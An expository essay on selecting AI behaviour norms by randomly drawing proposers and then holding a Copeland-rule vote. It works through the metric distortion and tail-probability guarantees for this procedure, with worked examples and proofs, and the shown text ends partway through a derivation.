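# Choosing AI behaviour norms by sampled proposals and a vote: what the tail guarantee covers

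## The procedure and how its outcome is measured

A behaviour norm for an AI model is a rule for how the model should behave in a class of situations. The companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, write these norms, publish many of them and train their models to follow them. People disagree about many of the norms, and a company or a public body could let the people affected decide. One way is for the organisers to draw a few people at random, ask each for the norm they like best, and then have everyone vote among the proposed norms.

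Fain, Fan and Munagala (2020), in *Concentration of Distortion*, studied this procedure as a general method of collective choice, using city budgets as their example. They proved that the chance of a result far worse than the best available option falls exponentially with the number of people who propose, however many voters or possible options there are. The proof rests on assumptions that may hold for city budgets but not for AI behaviour.

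### What the norms are and who writes them

Suppose a user asks a chatbot for help with a business plan for a tobacco company. The chatbot could write the plan, or it could first ask the user to justify the venture ethically. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) lists the first reply as correct and the second as a violation. Many people would disagree, because they think a reply about a product that kills its customers should include at least a sentence of warning.

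Political and moral opinions are another case. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that under OpenAI's current norm, the model can take a side when a user asks it to and should otherwise approach questions objectively. One person might want a chatbot never to take sides on abortion, even on request. Another might find neutrality evasive when she thinks the question has an obvious answer.

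More capable models will not end such disputes, so someone still has to decide them. OpenAI concedes that models often work in areas with no single morally correct answer that everyone could accept, and that intelligence alone does not settle which trade-offs to make.

As of late 2026, a company usually chooses the norms for its AI's behaviour. OpenAI publishes its norms in the Model Spec, which first appeared in 2024. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record four revisions between September 2025 and August 2026, one of which included some changes based on public input. A larger rewrite followed on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* presents the new text as a reorganisation around five underlying values, which Constantin lists as faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Hardly anyone objects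 to these values, but they often conflict, as Mowshowitz (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, and OpenAI has to decide in the norms which value gives way.

According to OpenAI, anyone at the company can propose a change to the Model Spec, dozens of people have written parts of it, and a group drawn from several departments approves the final wording. A small set of its rules is fixed, and the rest are defaults that users or developers can override. This makes the disagreement less intense but doesn't end it, because a default still applies in every conversation where nobody asks for something else.

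Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* (2026) announced the present approach on 22 January and describes the constitution as a crucial part of training that directly shapes Claude's behaviour. According to Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, many people inside and outside the company contributed to the document, as did several Claude models, and it has final authority over the company's other guidance for Claude. Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with Anthropic's emphasis on character and virtue. It is easier to imagine a vote on rules than on character. Constantin notes that Microsoft published its own rulebook in September 2026. OpenAI has asked the public where it disagrees with the balance in the October text, which invites comments but does not let the public decide.

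### Drawing proposers, then voting

People can't make the choice by ranking every possible norm, because there are too many to list. Fain and colleagues give the example of a budget election in Cambridge, Massachusetts, where 23 candidate projects made for more than eight million possible sets of projects. A rulebook that settled 23 separate yes-or-no questions would have just as many possible versions, and there is no limit to the number of norms that could be written in free prose. Even when the list is short, real elections ask for far less than a full ranking. New York City's ballots have room for five choices and San Francisco's for ten (Sun and Zhu, 2026, *Deterministic Metric Distortion of Top-2 Voting*).

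So the procedure uses people to shorten the list. In the version that Fain and colleagues analyse for full participation, it runs as follows:

1. The organisers draw k proposers at random. Every person has the same chance at every draw, and a person whose name has come up goes back into the pool, so the same person can come up twice.
2. Each proposer names the norm he or she likes best among all possible norms. These norms form the ballot. It holds at most k norms, and fewer if two proposers agree.
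3. All the people affected compare the norms on the ballot, and the Copeland rule picks the winner.

The Copeland rule elects the option that wins the most head-to-head majority contests:

Copeland score of norm a = number of norms b on the ballot that a majority ranks below a

The norm with the highest score wins. This rule is old, and some AI training already uses it in effect. Developers commonly train models on people's judgments about which of two responses is better, and many reduce those judgments to a majority verdict for each pair before training. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) observe in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that this amounts to the Copeland rule.

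In a less demanding variant called limited participation, which suits a committee, only the proposers take part in the final vote. For a norm that affects millions of users, full participation is the natural reading, and "the procedure" means that version from here on.

Part of the procedure's appeal is that most people have little to do. The k proposers have to spell out a norm, but ordinary voters only compare the k finished proposals and never have to invent a norm or survey the possible ones. This fits a point Halpern and colleagues stress about AI in particular, that people are far better at recognising acceptable behaviour than at spelling it out.

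Cities already use a similar procedure, participatory budgeting, to let residents decide how to spend part of a public budget. A small group typically draws up the proposals, and a much larger one votes on them.

### Five people and a shopkeeper's question

A small example makes it easier to follow how a result is measured as good or bad. When OpenAI introduced the Model Spec in 2024, one of its examples was a shopkeeper who asks which shoplifting methods to look out for. OpenAI's ideal reply lists common methods, and its non-ideal reply is a refusal. Norms for such questions can be placed on a line from 0 ("refuse") to 1 ("answer fully"). In this example, the only possible norms are the two ends and a compromise at 0.5, where the model describes warning signs but no techniques. Five people have positions on the same line, at 0.1, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9.

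The cost of a norm to a person is a number that measures how bad the norm is for them, where zero means they have no complaint. The cost of norm a to person i is usually written d(i, a). In the example, the cost is the distance on the line between the person and the norm.

| Person's position | Refuse (0) | Warning signs only (0.5) | Answer fully (1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
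| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 |

The bottom row holds the social costs. The social cost of a norm is the average of all affected people's costs for it:

SC(a) = [d(1, a) + d(2, a) + … + d(n, a)] / n

Here n is the number of people affected. Some writers use the total instead of the average, which does not affect what follows because n cancels out of every ratio.

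The optimum is the norm with the lowest social cost among all possible norms, whether or not anyone proposes it. Its social cost is written μ:

μ = the smallest value of SC(a) over all possible norms a

In the example the optimum is the compromise, and μ is 0.2. The cost ratio of a result is the social cost of the chosen norm W divided by the optimum's:

cost ratio = SC(W) / μ

A ratio of 1 is the best possible. Either extreme norm has a ratio of 0.5 / 0.2 = 2.5, so on average people are two and a half times as badly off under it as they need to be.

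The people at 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 would each propose the compromise, the person at 0.1 would propose refusal, and the person at 0.9 would propose a full answer. If the organisers draw one person and adopt that person's favourite without a vote, they have a 40% chance of adopting an extreme norm.

With two proposers and a vote, the compromise wins whenever it is on the ballot, because four of the five people prefer it to refusal and four prefer it to a full answer. An extreme norm can win only if both proposers name one, which happens with probability 0.4 × 0.4 = 16%. In half of those cases the proposers name opposite extremes, and the vote is tied because the person in the middle is indifferent. The ratio is 2.5 whichever extreme wins. With three proposers, the probability that all of them name an extreme norm is 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 6.4%. Each further proposer multiplies this probability by 0.4,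 so it falls exponentially with the number of proposers.

Letting everyone vote, rather than only the three proposers, lowers the chance of an extreme result from 20.8% to 6.4%. If only the proposers voted, two people at the same end could outvote a third who had proposed the compromise. With two proposers as the only voters and a coin toss to break ties, the chance would be 40%, no lower than with a single proposer who decides alone.

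The example is an easy case for the procedure because its optimum is also the most common favourite, so a small draw will probably contain it. With millions of possible norms, most draws will miss the optimum, and a useful guarantee has to show that a norm tolerably close to it gets onto the ballot and that the vote does not then reject that norm.

### Why the votes contain rankings and not costs

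If the organisers knew how far each option was from each person's position, they could calculate the best option without a vote. But ballots show only the order in which people rank the options. In a contest between refusal and a full answer, the people at 0.6 and 0.9 both vote for the full answer, even though refusal is only slightly farther than the full answer from the first person (0.6 against 0.4) and nine times as far from the second (0.9 against 0.1).

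The procedure asks people to rank norms rather than score how bad each one is for them, because scores have no common unit. One person's "7 out of 10" for an annoying refusal need not describe the same grievance as another's, and anyone who wanted to sway the result would have a reason to write down 10. People can also rank tactically, but "I prefer this norm to that one" at least means the same thing from everybody. Fain and colleagues therefore follow the standard model in this field, which assumes that people have true scores but cannot report them directly, and requires the procedure to do well for any true scores that could lie behind the rankings.

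The measure of success in that model is distortion, the worst expected cost ratio a procedure can have over all costs consistent with people's rankings. For a procedure f:

distortion(f) = the largest possible value of E[SC(W)] / μ

E is the average over the procedure's random draws, and W is the norm that f selects. "Largest possible" means the largest over all rankings and all costs that could have produced them.

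If the costs could be any numbers whatever, this worst case would be hopeless, so the model restricts them: the costs must come from a metric. A metric is an assignment of distances that obeys the triangle inequality, by which a direct route is never longer than a detour:

d(x, z) ≤ d(x, y) + d(y, z)

Gkatzelis, Halpern and Shah (2020), in *Resolving the Optimal Metric Distortion Conjecture*, spell out the remaining conditions, which are what one would expect of distances: they are never negative, they are the same in both directions, and only a point's distance to itself is zero. The points are people and norms together, and the cost of a norm to a person is the distance between the two. Applied twice, the triangle inequality turns into a claim about people's complaints alone:

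d(i, a) ≤ d(i, b) + d(j, b) + d(j, a)

If Ann objects little to norm b, and Bob objects little to either a or b, then Ann cannot object very much to a. Distances between points on a line always satisfy this condition. Whether people's complaints about AI models satisfy it too is an empirical question, and one could reasonably doubt that they do.

Even with a metric, rankings don't contain enough information for any way of counting them to guarantee the candidate with the lowest social cost. Sun and Zhu show this with two voters and two candidates. In the shopkeeper's case, suppose one voter prefers refusal and the other a full answer. A deterministic rule, one that always gives the same winner for the same ballots, has to pick one of the two, and nothing in the ballots favours either. Suppose it picks refusal. On a line with refusal at 0 and a full answer at 1, the voter who wanted refusal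 might be at 0.49, almost indifferent, and the other at 1. The social cost of refusal is then (0.49 + 1) / 2 = 0.745, that of a full answer is (0.51 + 0) / 2 = 0.255, and the cost ratio is 2.92. As the first voter moves closer to 0.5, the ratio approaches 3. If the rule picks a full answer instead, the mirror image of this arrangement gives the same ratio. The same argument holds for two million voters who split evenly.

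Therefore, no deterministic rule can have a distortion below 3. Gkatzelis and colleagues proved that a rule with distortion exactly 3 exists, provided voters rank all the options. The Copeland rule has distortion 5, however many options are on the ballot. Plurality voting, in which each person names one favourite and the most-named option wins, has distortion 2m − 1 with m options, or 19 with ten. Choosing at random can lower the distortion somewhat. In the divided example, a coin toss between the two norms brings the expected ratio down to about 2. The best randomised rule that Sun and Zhu report achieves a distortion of 2.1441 in general, and the proven lower bound for randomised rules is 2.1126.

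These figures are all averages over the procedure's random draws, but a body that sets a norm for millions of people draws only once. In the five-person example, letting a single proposer decide alone gives an expected ratio of 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 2.5 = 1.6, although the ratio in any one run is either 1 or 2.5. In general, this one-person method has a distortion of at most 3, but Fain and colleagues warn that a procedure with a good average can still do much worse in a particular run. They offer a tail guarantee instead, which is an upper limit on the probability that the cost ratio exceeds a given number c.

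### The argument in four premises

The case for choosing AI norms this way rests on a theorem and a moral claim. The theorem gives a probability if the draws are fair, people can name and compare norms, and costs behave like distances. The moral claim is that a low social cost is the right goal. Without it, the probability would still be correct but would not be a reason to choose norms this way.

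1. Proposers and voters are fair samples. Everyone whom the norm affects has the same chance of becoming a proposer, and the people who take part in the final vote are all those affected, or a group that mirrors them.
2. Each person can name and compare whole norms. A proposer can identify the norm he or she likes best among all possible ones, and a voter can tell which of two proposed norms he or she prefers.
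3. Costs behave like distances. How bad each norm is for each person fits some metric, even though nobody knows which.
4. The lowest total cost is the right target. One norm is better than another if its social cost is lower.

A body that draws k proposers and then holds a final vote under the Copeland rule is unlikely to adopt a norm far worse than the best one available. When there are many voters and c is above 11, the probability that the cost ratio exceeds c is at most (11/c)^k, whatever the number of possible norms.

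## The guarantee and its proof

Random dictatorship, which lets one randomly chosen proposer decide, does well on average but can go badly wrong. Both facts have short proofs that reappear in the proof of the main theorem.

### A good average with a bad tail

Write O for the optimum. Suppose the organisers draw person j, whose favourite norm is a. Person j likes a at least as much as O, so d(j, a) ≤ d(j, O), and by the triangle inequality the two norms are at most 2d(j, O) apart. Everyone else's cost for a is therefore at most their cost for O plus 2d(j, O). Averaging over all the people gives

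SC(a) ≤ μ + 2d(j, O)

Since j is equally likely to be anyone, the average of d(j, O) over the possible draws is the social cost of O, which is μ. The expected social cost is therefore at most μ + 2μ = 3μ.

*Randomized Social Choice Functions Under Metric Preferences* (Anshelevich and Postl, 2017) proves a slightly lower limit, 3 − 2/n for n people, and gives a case that comes arbitrarily close to it. In that case, O has zero cost for all but one of the n people. The last person is about halfway between O and a second norm, and very slightly prefers the second norm. If this person is drawn, the cost ratio is about 2n − 1. With a million people, random dictatorship has a one-in-a-million chance of adopting a norm nearly two million times as costly as the optimum. This possibility contributes almost 2 to the average ratio of about 3.

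A more ordinary case has two camps. Suppose a share s of people want a model to refuse every question about shoplifting methods, and everyone else wants it to answer. Each person has cost 0 for their own camp's norm and cost 1 for the other's. If s is below one half, answering is the optimum and μ = s. Refusing has social cost 1 − s, so its cost ratio is (1 − s)/s, and random dictatorship picks it with probability s.

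| Minority share s | Cost ratio if the minority's norm wins | Chance of this | Average cost ratio | Average of the squared ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 10% | 1.8 | 9 |
| 1% | 99 | 1% | 1.98 | 99 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 0.1% | 1.998 | 999 |

The average ratio stays below 2, but the average of its square grows without limit as the minority shrinks. Fain, Goel and colleagues (2017), in *Sequential Deliberation for Social Choice*, used this two-camp case to show that random dictatorship carries a risk that its average doesn't show. They proposed measuring risk by the average squared cost. If this is at most a fixed multiple of μ², the chance of a result γ times as costly as the optimum falls at least as fast as 1/γ². They preferred this measure to the standard deviation, which can favour a more predictable method even when its results are worse. For example, the standard deviation is zero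 for a method that always picks the same terrible norm.

If everyone ranked every possible norm, a deterministic rule could guarantee a ratio of 3 without a lottery. Kempe (2019), in *Communication, Distortion, and Randomness in Metric Voting*, considered three desirable properties of a voting method: low distortion, little communication from the voters, and no randomness. Known methods achieve any two of them, but Kempe proved that no method with a single round of voting achieves all three. If each voter sends b bits of information about m options in a single round, the distortion of a deterministic method is at least (2m − 4)/b − 1. For the eight million possible budgets in the Cambridge election and 100 bits per voter, this lower bound is about 160,000. Kempe also remarks that most organisations are wary of making important decisions by lot, probably because they dislike variance and unlikely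 but bad events. A tail guarantee partly addresses this concern by limiting the probability of bad events.

Most recent work on randomised rules has tried to improve the average instead. *Breaking the Metric Voting Distortion Barrier* (2023) gave the first rule with a distortion below 3, at 2.753. Shah's *Improving Randomized Metric Distortion to 2.1441* lowered this to 2.1441, with proofs that Shah obtained by guiding the language model GPT-5.6 Sol. The record is now 2.1248, according to *Beating Metric Distortion 3 by Randomizing over Two Candidates* (Seddighin and Seddighin, 2026), close to the proven lower bound of 2.1126.

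These rules need full rankings from everyone, and drawing proposers cannot match their averages. *Breaking the Metric Voting Distortion Barrier* points out that a rule that only ever elects somebody's favourite cannot guarantee an average below 3. A star-shaped arrangement, similar to one used by Seddighin and Seddighin, shows why. Norm O is at the centre, and each person is on a separate arm at distance 1 from O, with their favourite norm almost 1 farther out on the same arm. Each favourite is therefore almost 1 from its own supporter and almost 3 from everybody else, since the path between arms goes through the centre. With many people, the cost ratio is close to 3 regardless of who proposes or how many proposers there are. Extra proposers can't improve this worst case, but they can make very bad results rarer.

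### From moments to a tail guarantee

To measure how rare they are, Fain and colleagues extend the average squared cost to higher powers in *Concentration of Distortion*. Their measure is the normalised kth moment of distortion:

kth moment = the largest possible value of (E[SC(W)^k])^(1/k) / μ

The symbols mean the same as in the definition of distortion, which is the case k = 1. Raising the cost to a higher power gives bad results more weight. Taking the kth root returns the number to the scale of a cost ratio, so a procedure whose ratio is always 5 would score 5 for every k. In the two-camp case with a 1% minority, random dictatorship scores 1.98 for k = 1, 9.95 for k = 2 and 21.3 for k = 3.

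A limit on the kth moment also holds for all lower moments, but higher moments may have no limit. Random dictatorship, for example, has a first moment of at most 3 and no limit on its second.

The step from a moment to a probability uses Markov's inequality: if a quantity is never negative and has average A, the chance that it is at least t is at most A/t. For example, no more than a tenth of the households in a town can earn ten times the town's average income, since otherwise they would earn more than the whole town does. Apply this to the kth power of the cost ratio R = SC(W)/μ. The ratio exceeds c exactly when R^k exceeds c^k, so if M is an upper limit on the kth moment,

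P(R > c) ≤ E[R^k] / c^k ≤ (M/c)^k

Random dictatorship guarantees only k = 1 and M = 3, which gives a limit of 3/c, so a ratio above 30 might occur one time in ten. The limit becomes far stronger if k can grow while M stays the same. Fain and colleagues prove that the procedure with k proposers and a full vote has a kth moment of at most about 11, whatever the values of k, the number of people and the number of norms.

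### Why the kth moment needs k proposers

Return to the two camps, and suppose there are only k − 1 proposers. With probability s^(k−1) all of them belong to the minority. The ballot then contains nothing but the minority's norm, which wins under any voting rule. This event alone adds the following amount to the average of R^k:

s^(k−1) × ((1 − s)/s)^k = (1 − s)^k / s

The kth root of this is (1 − s)/s^(1/k). If the minority is one person out of n, then s = 1/n and the kth moment is at least (1 − 1/n) × n^(1/k), which grows without limit as n does. In a population of a million, the second moment with one proposer is at least about 1,000, and the third moment with two proposers is at least about 100.

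Adding one more proposer removes the problem. The chance that all k proposers come from the minority is s^k, so the factor s^k cancels and the event contributes only (1 − s)^k, which is less than 1 however small the minority is.

The same case limits how good any tail guarantee of this kind can be. If s = 1/(c + 1), the minority's norm has a cost ratio of exactly c, and it is alone on the ballot with probability (1/(c + 1))^k. No voting rule in the second step can prevent this. The published guarantee, (11/c)^k, therefore has the right form, since it also falls exponentially in k, but its base of 11/c is larger than 1/(c + 1). Fain and colleagues say that the 11 comes from their analysis and may be improvable.

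Asking more people for their favourites, or for their top five, cannot replace the vote. Fain, Goel and colleagues (2018) proved in *Random Dictators with a Random Referee* that if a method asks people only for a fixed number of top choices, its average squared ratio can grow in proportion to the number of options, even if it asks everyone. Such a method has no information about whether people find the remaining options nearly as good or intolerable. Somebody has to compare norms that other people proposed, though in their method a single comparison by one random person is enough to limit the second moment.

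The 2018 paper also explains why a small panel has to be chosen at random. Any fixed way of choosing a few people to ask ignores almost everyone in a large population, and those people might all have zero cost for a norm that nobody on the panel prefers.

### The proof when everyone votes

The proof compares the winner W with the optimum O through a chain of people and norms. Each link is short, and only one involves chance. This version follows Fain and colleagues, with a few simplifications that are derived from their inequalities but do not appear in the paper.

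More than half of all people are within distance 2μ of O. The average distance from O is μ by definition, and if half or more of the people were farther away than 2μ, their distances alone would push the average above μ. We call the people within 2μ the central group, though nobody needs to know who belongs to it.

Next, take the proposer who is closest to O, and let X be that proposer's distance from it. The norm he or she proposes, b, costs the proposer no more than O would, because it is the proposer's favourite. So the proposer is within X of both norms, and

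d(O, b) ≤ 2X

If any proposer is close to O, this puts at least one norm close to O on the ballot. The vote could still reject b for a worse norm, so the proof has to show that the winner can't be much worse than b.

Suppose norm y wins or ties against norm z in a head-to-head contest. At least half of the people voted for y, and more than half of the people are in the central group, so at least one person j belongs to both sets. Person j is within 2μ of O and finds y no worse than z. The triangle inequality, used twice, gives

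d(O, y) ≤ d(O, j) + d(j, y) ≤ d(O, j) + d(j, z) ≤ 2d(O, j) + d(O, z) ≤ 4μ + d(O, z)

In words, a norm that holds its own against z can be at most 4μ farther from the optimum than z is.

This would nearly finish the proof if W always beat b, but the Copeland winner can lose individual contests. Suppose a third of the people rank three norms in the order A, B, C, a third in the order B, C, A, and a third in the order C, A, B. Then A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each by two to one. Each norm has one win and one loss, so whichever one a tie-break selects has lost to one of the others.

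The argument still works because, for any other norm b on the ballot, the Copeland winner W either at least ties with b or beats some norm that at least ties with b. Suppose instead that b beat W and every norm that W beats. Then b would have all of W's wins plus one against W itself, so W would not have the highest score. Kempe calls the norms with this property the uncovered set. From each of them, a path of at most two majority contests leads to every other option. In the cycle above, for example, A loses to C but beats B, which beats C.

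So at most two contests separate W from b, and each adds at most 4μ:

d(O, W) ≤ 8μ + d(O, b) ≤ 8μ + 2X

Everyone's cost for W is at most their cost for O plus the distance between O and W. Averaging over all people,

SC(W) ≤ μ + d(O, W) ≤ 9μ + 2X

In the shopkeeper's example, where μ is 0.2, suppose the proposers are the people at 0.1 and 0.9. Both are 0.4 from the compromise, so the inequality bounds the social cost at 9 × 0.2 + 2 × 0.4 = 2.6. The actual social cost of either extreme norm is 0.5. The bound is loose, as expected, because it combines worst cases that can hardly all occur at once.

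A shorter proof of a similar result would use the distortion of the Copeland rule, which Anshelevich, Bhardwaj and Postl (2015) showed to be at most 5 in *Approximating Optimal Social Choice under Metric Preferences*. The norm b has a cost of at most μ + 2X, so the winner's cost would be at most five times that, 5μ + 10X. This proof is also valid, but the large multiple of X would give a constant of 15 instead of 11. Fain and colleagues avoid this step, but they acknowledge a drawback, which is that rules with lower distortion than Copeland's do not automatically give a better constant.

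Only X is still random. It is the smallest of k distances X₁, X₂, …, X_k, one for each proposer. Each of them has average μ, because each proposer is equally likely to be anyone, and they are independent, because the organisers make each draw without regard to the others. The smallest of the k numbers is no larger than any of them, so its kth power is no larger than their product:

X^k ≤ X₁ × X₂ × … × X_k

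For independent quantities the average of a product is the product of the averages. The right-hand side therefore has average μ^k, and

E[X^k] ≤ μ^k

Fain and colleagues prove the same inequality, which is the main step in the theorem's proof, by a longer calculation that sums over all the distances a proposer could have. A single proposer's distance can have an enormous kth moment, because one person in a million may be extremely far from the optimum. But the closest of k proposers is that far away only if every draw picks such a person.

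To combine the two parts for k = 2, square the limit on the social cost:

E[SC(W)²] ≤ 81μ² + 36μ × E[X] + 4E[X²] ≤ (81 + 36 + 4)μ² = 121μ² = (11μ)²

The same expansion works for every k, because a bound on the kth moment of X also holds for lower moments. It gives E[SC(W)^k] ≤ (9 + 2)^k × μ^k, so the normalised kth moment is at most 11. By Markov's inequality, the probability that the cost ratio exceeds c is at most (11/c)^k. This bound is informative only when c is greater than 11, since otherwise it is at least 1.

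The constant in the published theorem is 11 + 8/(n − 2) for n people, which approaches 11 as n grows. The extra term arises because Fain and colleagues widen the central group slightly so that it contains at least n/2 + 1 people. The overlap argument needs only more than n/2 people, which the radius 2μ already provides, so the constant 11 holds for small populations too.

The proof involves at most four norms: the optimum, the closest proposer's norm, the winner, and perhaps one in between. It does not depend on the total number of possible norms, so adding a million that nobody in the chain proposes or prefers would change nothing, provided μ stays the same.

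### When only the proposers vote

A committee that both proposes and votes needs more members to limit the same moment. Fain and colleagues show that 2k − 1 people are enough to limit the kth moment, and the limit is now 17. The proof can't rely on the central group, because a small sample may include few or none of its members, so it uses the committee's own median instead.

Let Y be the median distance of the 2k − 1 members from O. Then k members, a majority, are within Y of O. Each of these inner members proposes a norm within 2Y of O, so every inner member is within 3Y of all k inner proposals. A norm more than 4Y from O would be more than 3Y from every inner member. The inner members would all vote against it, so it would lose to all k of their proposals.

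A Copeland winner cannot lose that often. With 2k − 1 proposals on the ballot, each one takes part in 2k − 2 contests, and the average number of wins is k − 1. The winner has at least the average number of wins and hence at most k − 1 losses. So W is within 4Y of O, and

SC(W) ≤ μ + 4Y

The paper's definition of the ballot merges identical proposals, but its count of wins and losses here assumes 2k − 1 separate entries. A committee that wants to rely on this proof should keep duplicates as separate entries and score a tie between two of them as half a win each. The proof for full participation works for a ballot of any size, so merging duplicates doesn't affect it.

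The median needs a different argument from the minimum. At least k of the 2k − 1 distances are Y or larger, so Y^k is at most the product of those k distances, and therefore at most the sum of the products for every possible choice of k members. There are fewer than 4^k such choices, and each product has average μ^k, so E[Y^k] ≤ (4μ)^k. Replacing Y with 4μ in the inequality above gives μ + 16μ = 17μ. The probability of a cost ratio above c is then at most (17/c)^k for c of at least 17.

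With 2k − 2 members, the guarantee fails. In the two-camp case, such a committee may have k − 1 people from each camp and so produce a tied vote. A rule that treats all voters alike then has no basis for favouring the camp that is larger in the population. If it picks the minority's norm half the time, the kth moment again grows as n^(1/k). With two members and the same tie-break, the minority's norm wins with probability s² + s(1 − s) = s, the same as under random dictatorship.

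The chances for a 1% minority show how much the wider vote contributes:

| People drawn | Minority's norm wins if everyone votes | Minority's norm wins if only those drawn vote |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| 2 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 |
| 3 | 1 in 1 million | about 1 in 3,400 |
| 4 | 1 in 100 million | about 1 in 3,400 |
| 5 | 1 in 10 billion | about 1 in 100,000 |

If everyone votes, one proposer from the majority is enough to prevent the bad result. If a committee votes instead, the majority must also hold most of the seats drawn. Adding one member to an odd-sized committee doesn't improve the guarantee, because the extra vote can only widen a win or turn a one-vote win into a tie.

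### Where the premises enter

The main proof relies on fair sampling in two places. In the draw, each proposer's distance from O must average μ, and the draws must be independent. Suppose the organisers drew one person at random and filled the other k − 1 places with that person's like-minded friends. Each proposer might still have an average distance of μ, but X would be roughly the first person's distance, and the tail would be as bad as that of random dictatorship. In the final vote, the central group must be more than half of the voters, not just of the people affected. If most of its members don't vote, a majority of voters may include nobody close to O, and the proof then sets no limit on how far away the winner can be. If a committee votes on its own proposals, only the draw needs to be fair.

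The proof takes only two facts from people's answers, and both rest on people's ability to name and compare norms. The first is that the closest proposer is no worse off under the norm they propose than under O. This is a demanding condition, because the proposer may never have thought of O and still has to propose something they like at least as much. The second is that a person who votes for y over z is in fact no worse off under y. The proof needs this from only one central voter in each contest, but no one can tell beforehand who that will be.

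The main proof relies mainly on the triangle inequality. It uses the inequality once for the closest proposer, twice in each of the two contests, and once more to turn the distance between O and W into a limit on everyone's cost. That distance measures how different the two norms are, not a cost to any person, and it makes it possible to draw a conclusion about millions of people from one central voter's preference. This is the earlier inference from Bob's complaints to Ann's, applied to everyone at once. Without the triangle inequality, j's vote would be evidence only about j.

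Choosing the norm with the lowest total cost as the target determines what O and μ stand for, but no step of the proof uses the fact that O has the lowest social cost. The same argument shows that, for any norm Z, the winner's social cost is at most nine times that of Z plus twice the distance from Z to the closest proposer. For a body that cares about the average cost, the optimum is the most demanding choice of Z.

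## What the guarantee says in numbers

Suppose a company wants at least a 99% chance of avoiding a very bad norm. The number of proposers it needs depends on how high a cost ratio it counts as very bad. Under the published bound, the chance of a cost ratio above c with k proposers is at most (11/c)^k. If c = 22, each proposer halves this limit, so seven proposers lower it to 1/128, or about 0.8%. If c = 12, each proposer lowers it by only a twelfth, so the company needs 53 proposers.

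Even a ratio of 12 is a very bad result. In the two-camp case, it requires a minority of one person in 13 to get its way against everyone else, and a ratio of 22 requires a minority of one in 23. So the published guarantee mainly limits the chance that a fringe norm wins. It does not cover norms with a ratio of 3 or 5, which many people would already call bad.

### A sharper bound from the same inequality

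Fain and colleagues reach their bound through the kth moment. Their proof also yields a better one, which the paper doesn't state. The derivation starts from the inequality that limits the winner's social cost by X, the distance between the optimum and the closest proposer:

SC(W) ≤ 9μ + 2X

If the cost ratio exceeds c, then 9μ + 2X is greater than cμ, so X is greater than (c − 9)μ/2. Since X belongs to the closest proposer, all k proposers must be at least that far from the optimum. A proposer's distance averages μ, so by Markov's inequality each of them is that far away with probability at most 2/(c − 9). The draws are independent, so these probabilities multiply:

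P(cost ratio > c) ≤ (2/(c − 9))^k, for c above 11

The improvement comes from treating 9μ as a constant. The published argument raises the whole sum 9μ + 2X to the kth power, although only X is random.

For c = 13, the new bound is (1/2)^k because more than half of all people are within 2μ of the optimum. If at least one proposer is among them, the ratio is at most 9 + 4 = 13, and the chance that none of the k sampled proposers is among them is below (1/2)^k.

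The table gives the number of proposers that keeps the chance of exceeding c under 1%.

| Limit on the cost ratio, c | Published bound | Sharper bound | Fewest possible under any voting rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 53 | 12 | 2 |
| 15 | 15 | 5 | 2 |
| 22 | 7 | 3 | 2 |
| 50 | 4 | 2 | 2 |

The last column follows from the two-camp limit of (1/(c + 1))^k for k proposers. At c = 22, a single proposer leaves a risk of about 4.3%, so at least two are necessary. The sharper bound requires three, so improving it could save at most one proposer. At c = 12, the sharper bound requires 12 proposers, while the two-camp limit only shows that at least 2 are necessary.

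To reduce the failure chance from one in a hundred to one in a million, the company only has to roughly triple the number of proposers. At c = 22, it would then need 20 proposers under the published bound and 8 under the sharper one.

The same approach helps a committee that both proposes and votes. For c = 22, the published bound of (17/c)^k requires k = 18, or 35 members. The underlying inequality is SC(W) ≤ μ + 4Y, where Y is the median member's distance from the optimum. A ratio above 22 requires Y to exceed 5.25μ, and each member is that far away with probability at most 1/5.25, or 19%. With 11 members, the chance that six or more are that far away is at most 0.9%, so 11 members are enough, compared with three proposers when everyone votes.

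### A better rule in the final vote

It seems natural to replace the Copeland rule in the final vote with a rule of distortion 3, such as the one by Gkatzelis and colleagues. The closest proposer's norm has a social cost of at most μ + 2X, and the winner's is at most three times that of any norm on the ballot. This gives

SC(W) ≤ 3μ + 6X

The constant in the moment bound falls from 11 to 9, and the argument about the closest proposer gives a tail of (6/(c − 3))^k for c above 9. The new bound covers ratios between 9 and 11, which the Copeland bound does not, but above c = 12 the Copeland bound is smaller. At c = 22, the Copeland bound requires three proposers and the new one requires four, because the factor of 3 also multiplies the proposer's distance.

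A proof that uses the details of how the rule works avoids this multiplication. The simplest rule with distortion 3 is Plurality Veto, by Kizilkaya and Kempe. *Stable Voting Rules on the Edge of Optimal Metric Distortion* (Cai, Frank and colleagues, 2026) describes it in two steps. Each option starts with a score equal to its number of first-choice votes. The voters then take turns subtracting a point from the option they like least among those that still have points. The last option with points wins.

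When all three norms are on the ballot in the shopkeeper's example, refusal and the full answer start with one point each, and the compromise starts with three. The person at 0.1 takes away the full answer's only point, and the person at 0.4 takes away refusal's only point. The compromise wins because it is the only norm left.

To limit the winner's cost, take a person i who subtracts a point from norm a, and pair i with a person j whose first choice is a. There are as many subtractions as first choices, so everyone appears once in each role. The eventual winner W still had points at that moment, so i likes W at least as much as a:

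d(i, W) ≤ d(i, a) ≤ d(i, O) + d(j, O) + d(j, a)

Seddighin and Seddighin prove a version of this in which the optimum O is on the ballot, and j therefore likes a at least as much as O. Here O may be missing. But j still likes a at least as much as the closest proposer's norm, which is within 2X of O, so d(j, a) is at most d(j, O) + 2X. Averaging over all the pairs gives

SC(W) ≤ μ + 2μ + 2X = 3μ + 2X

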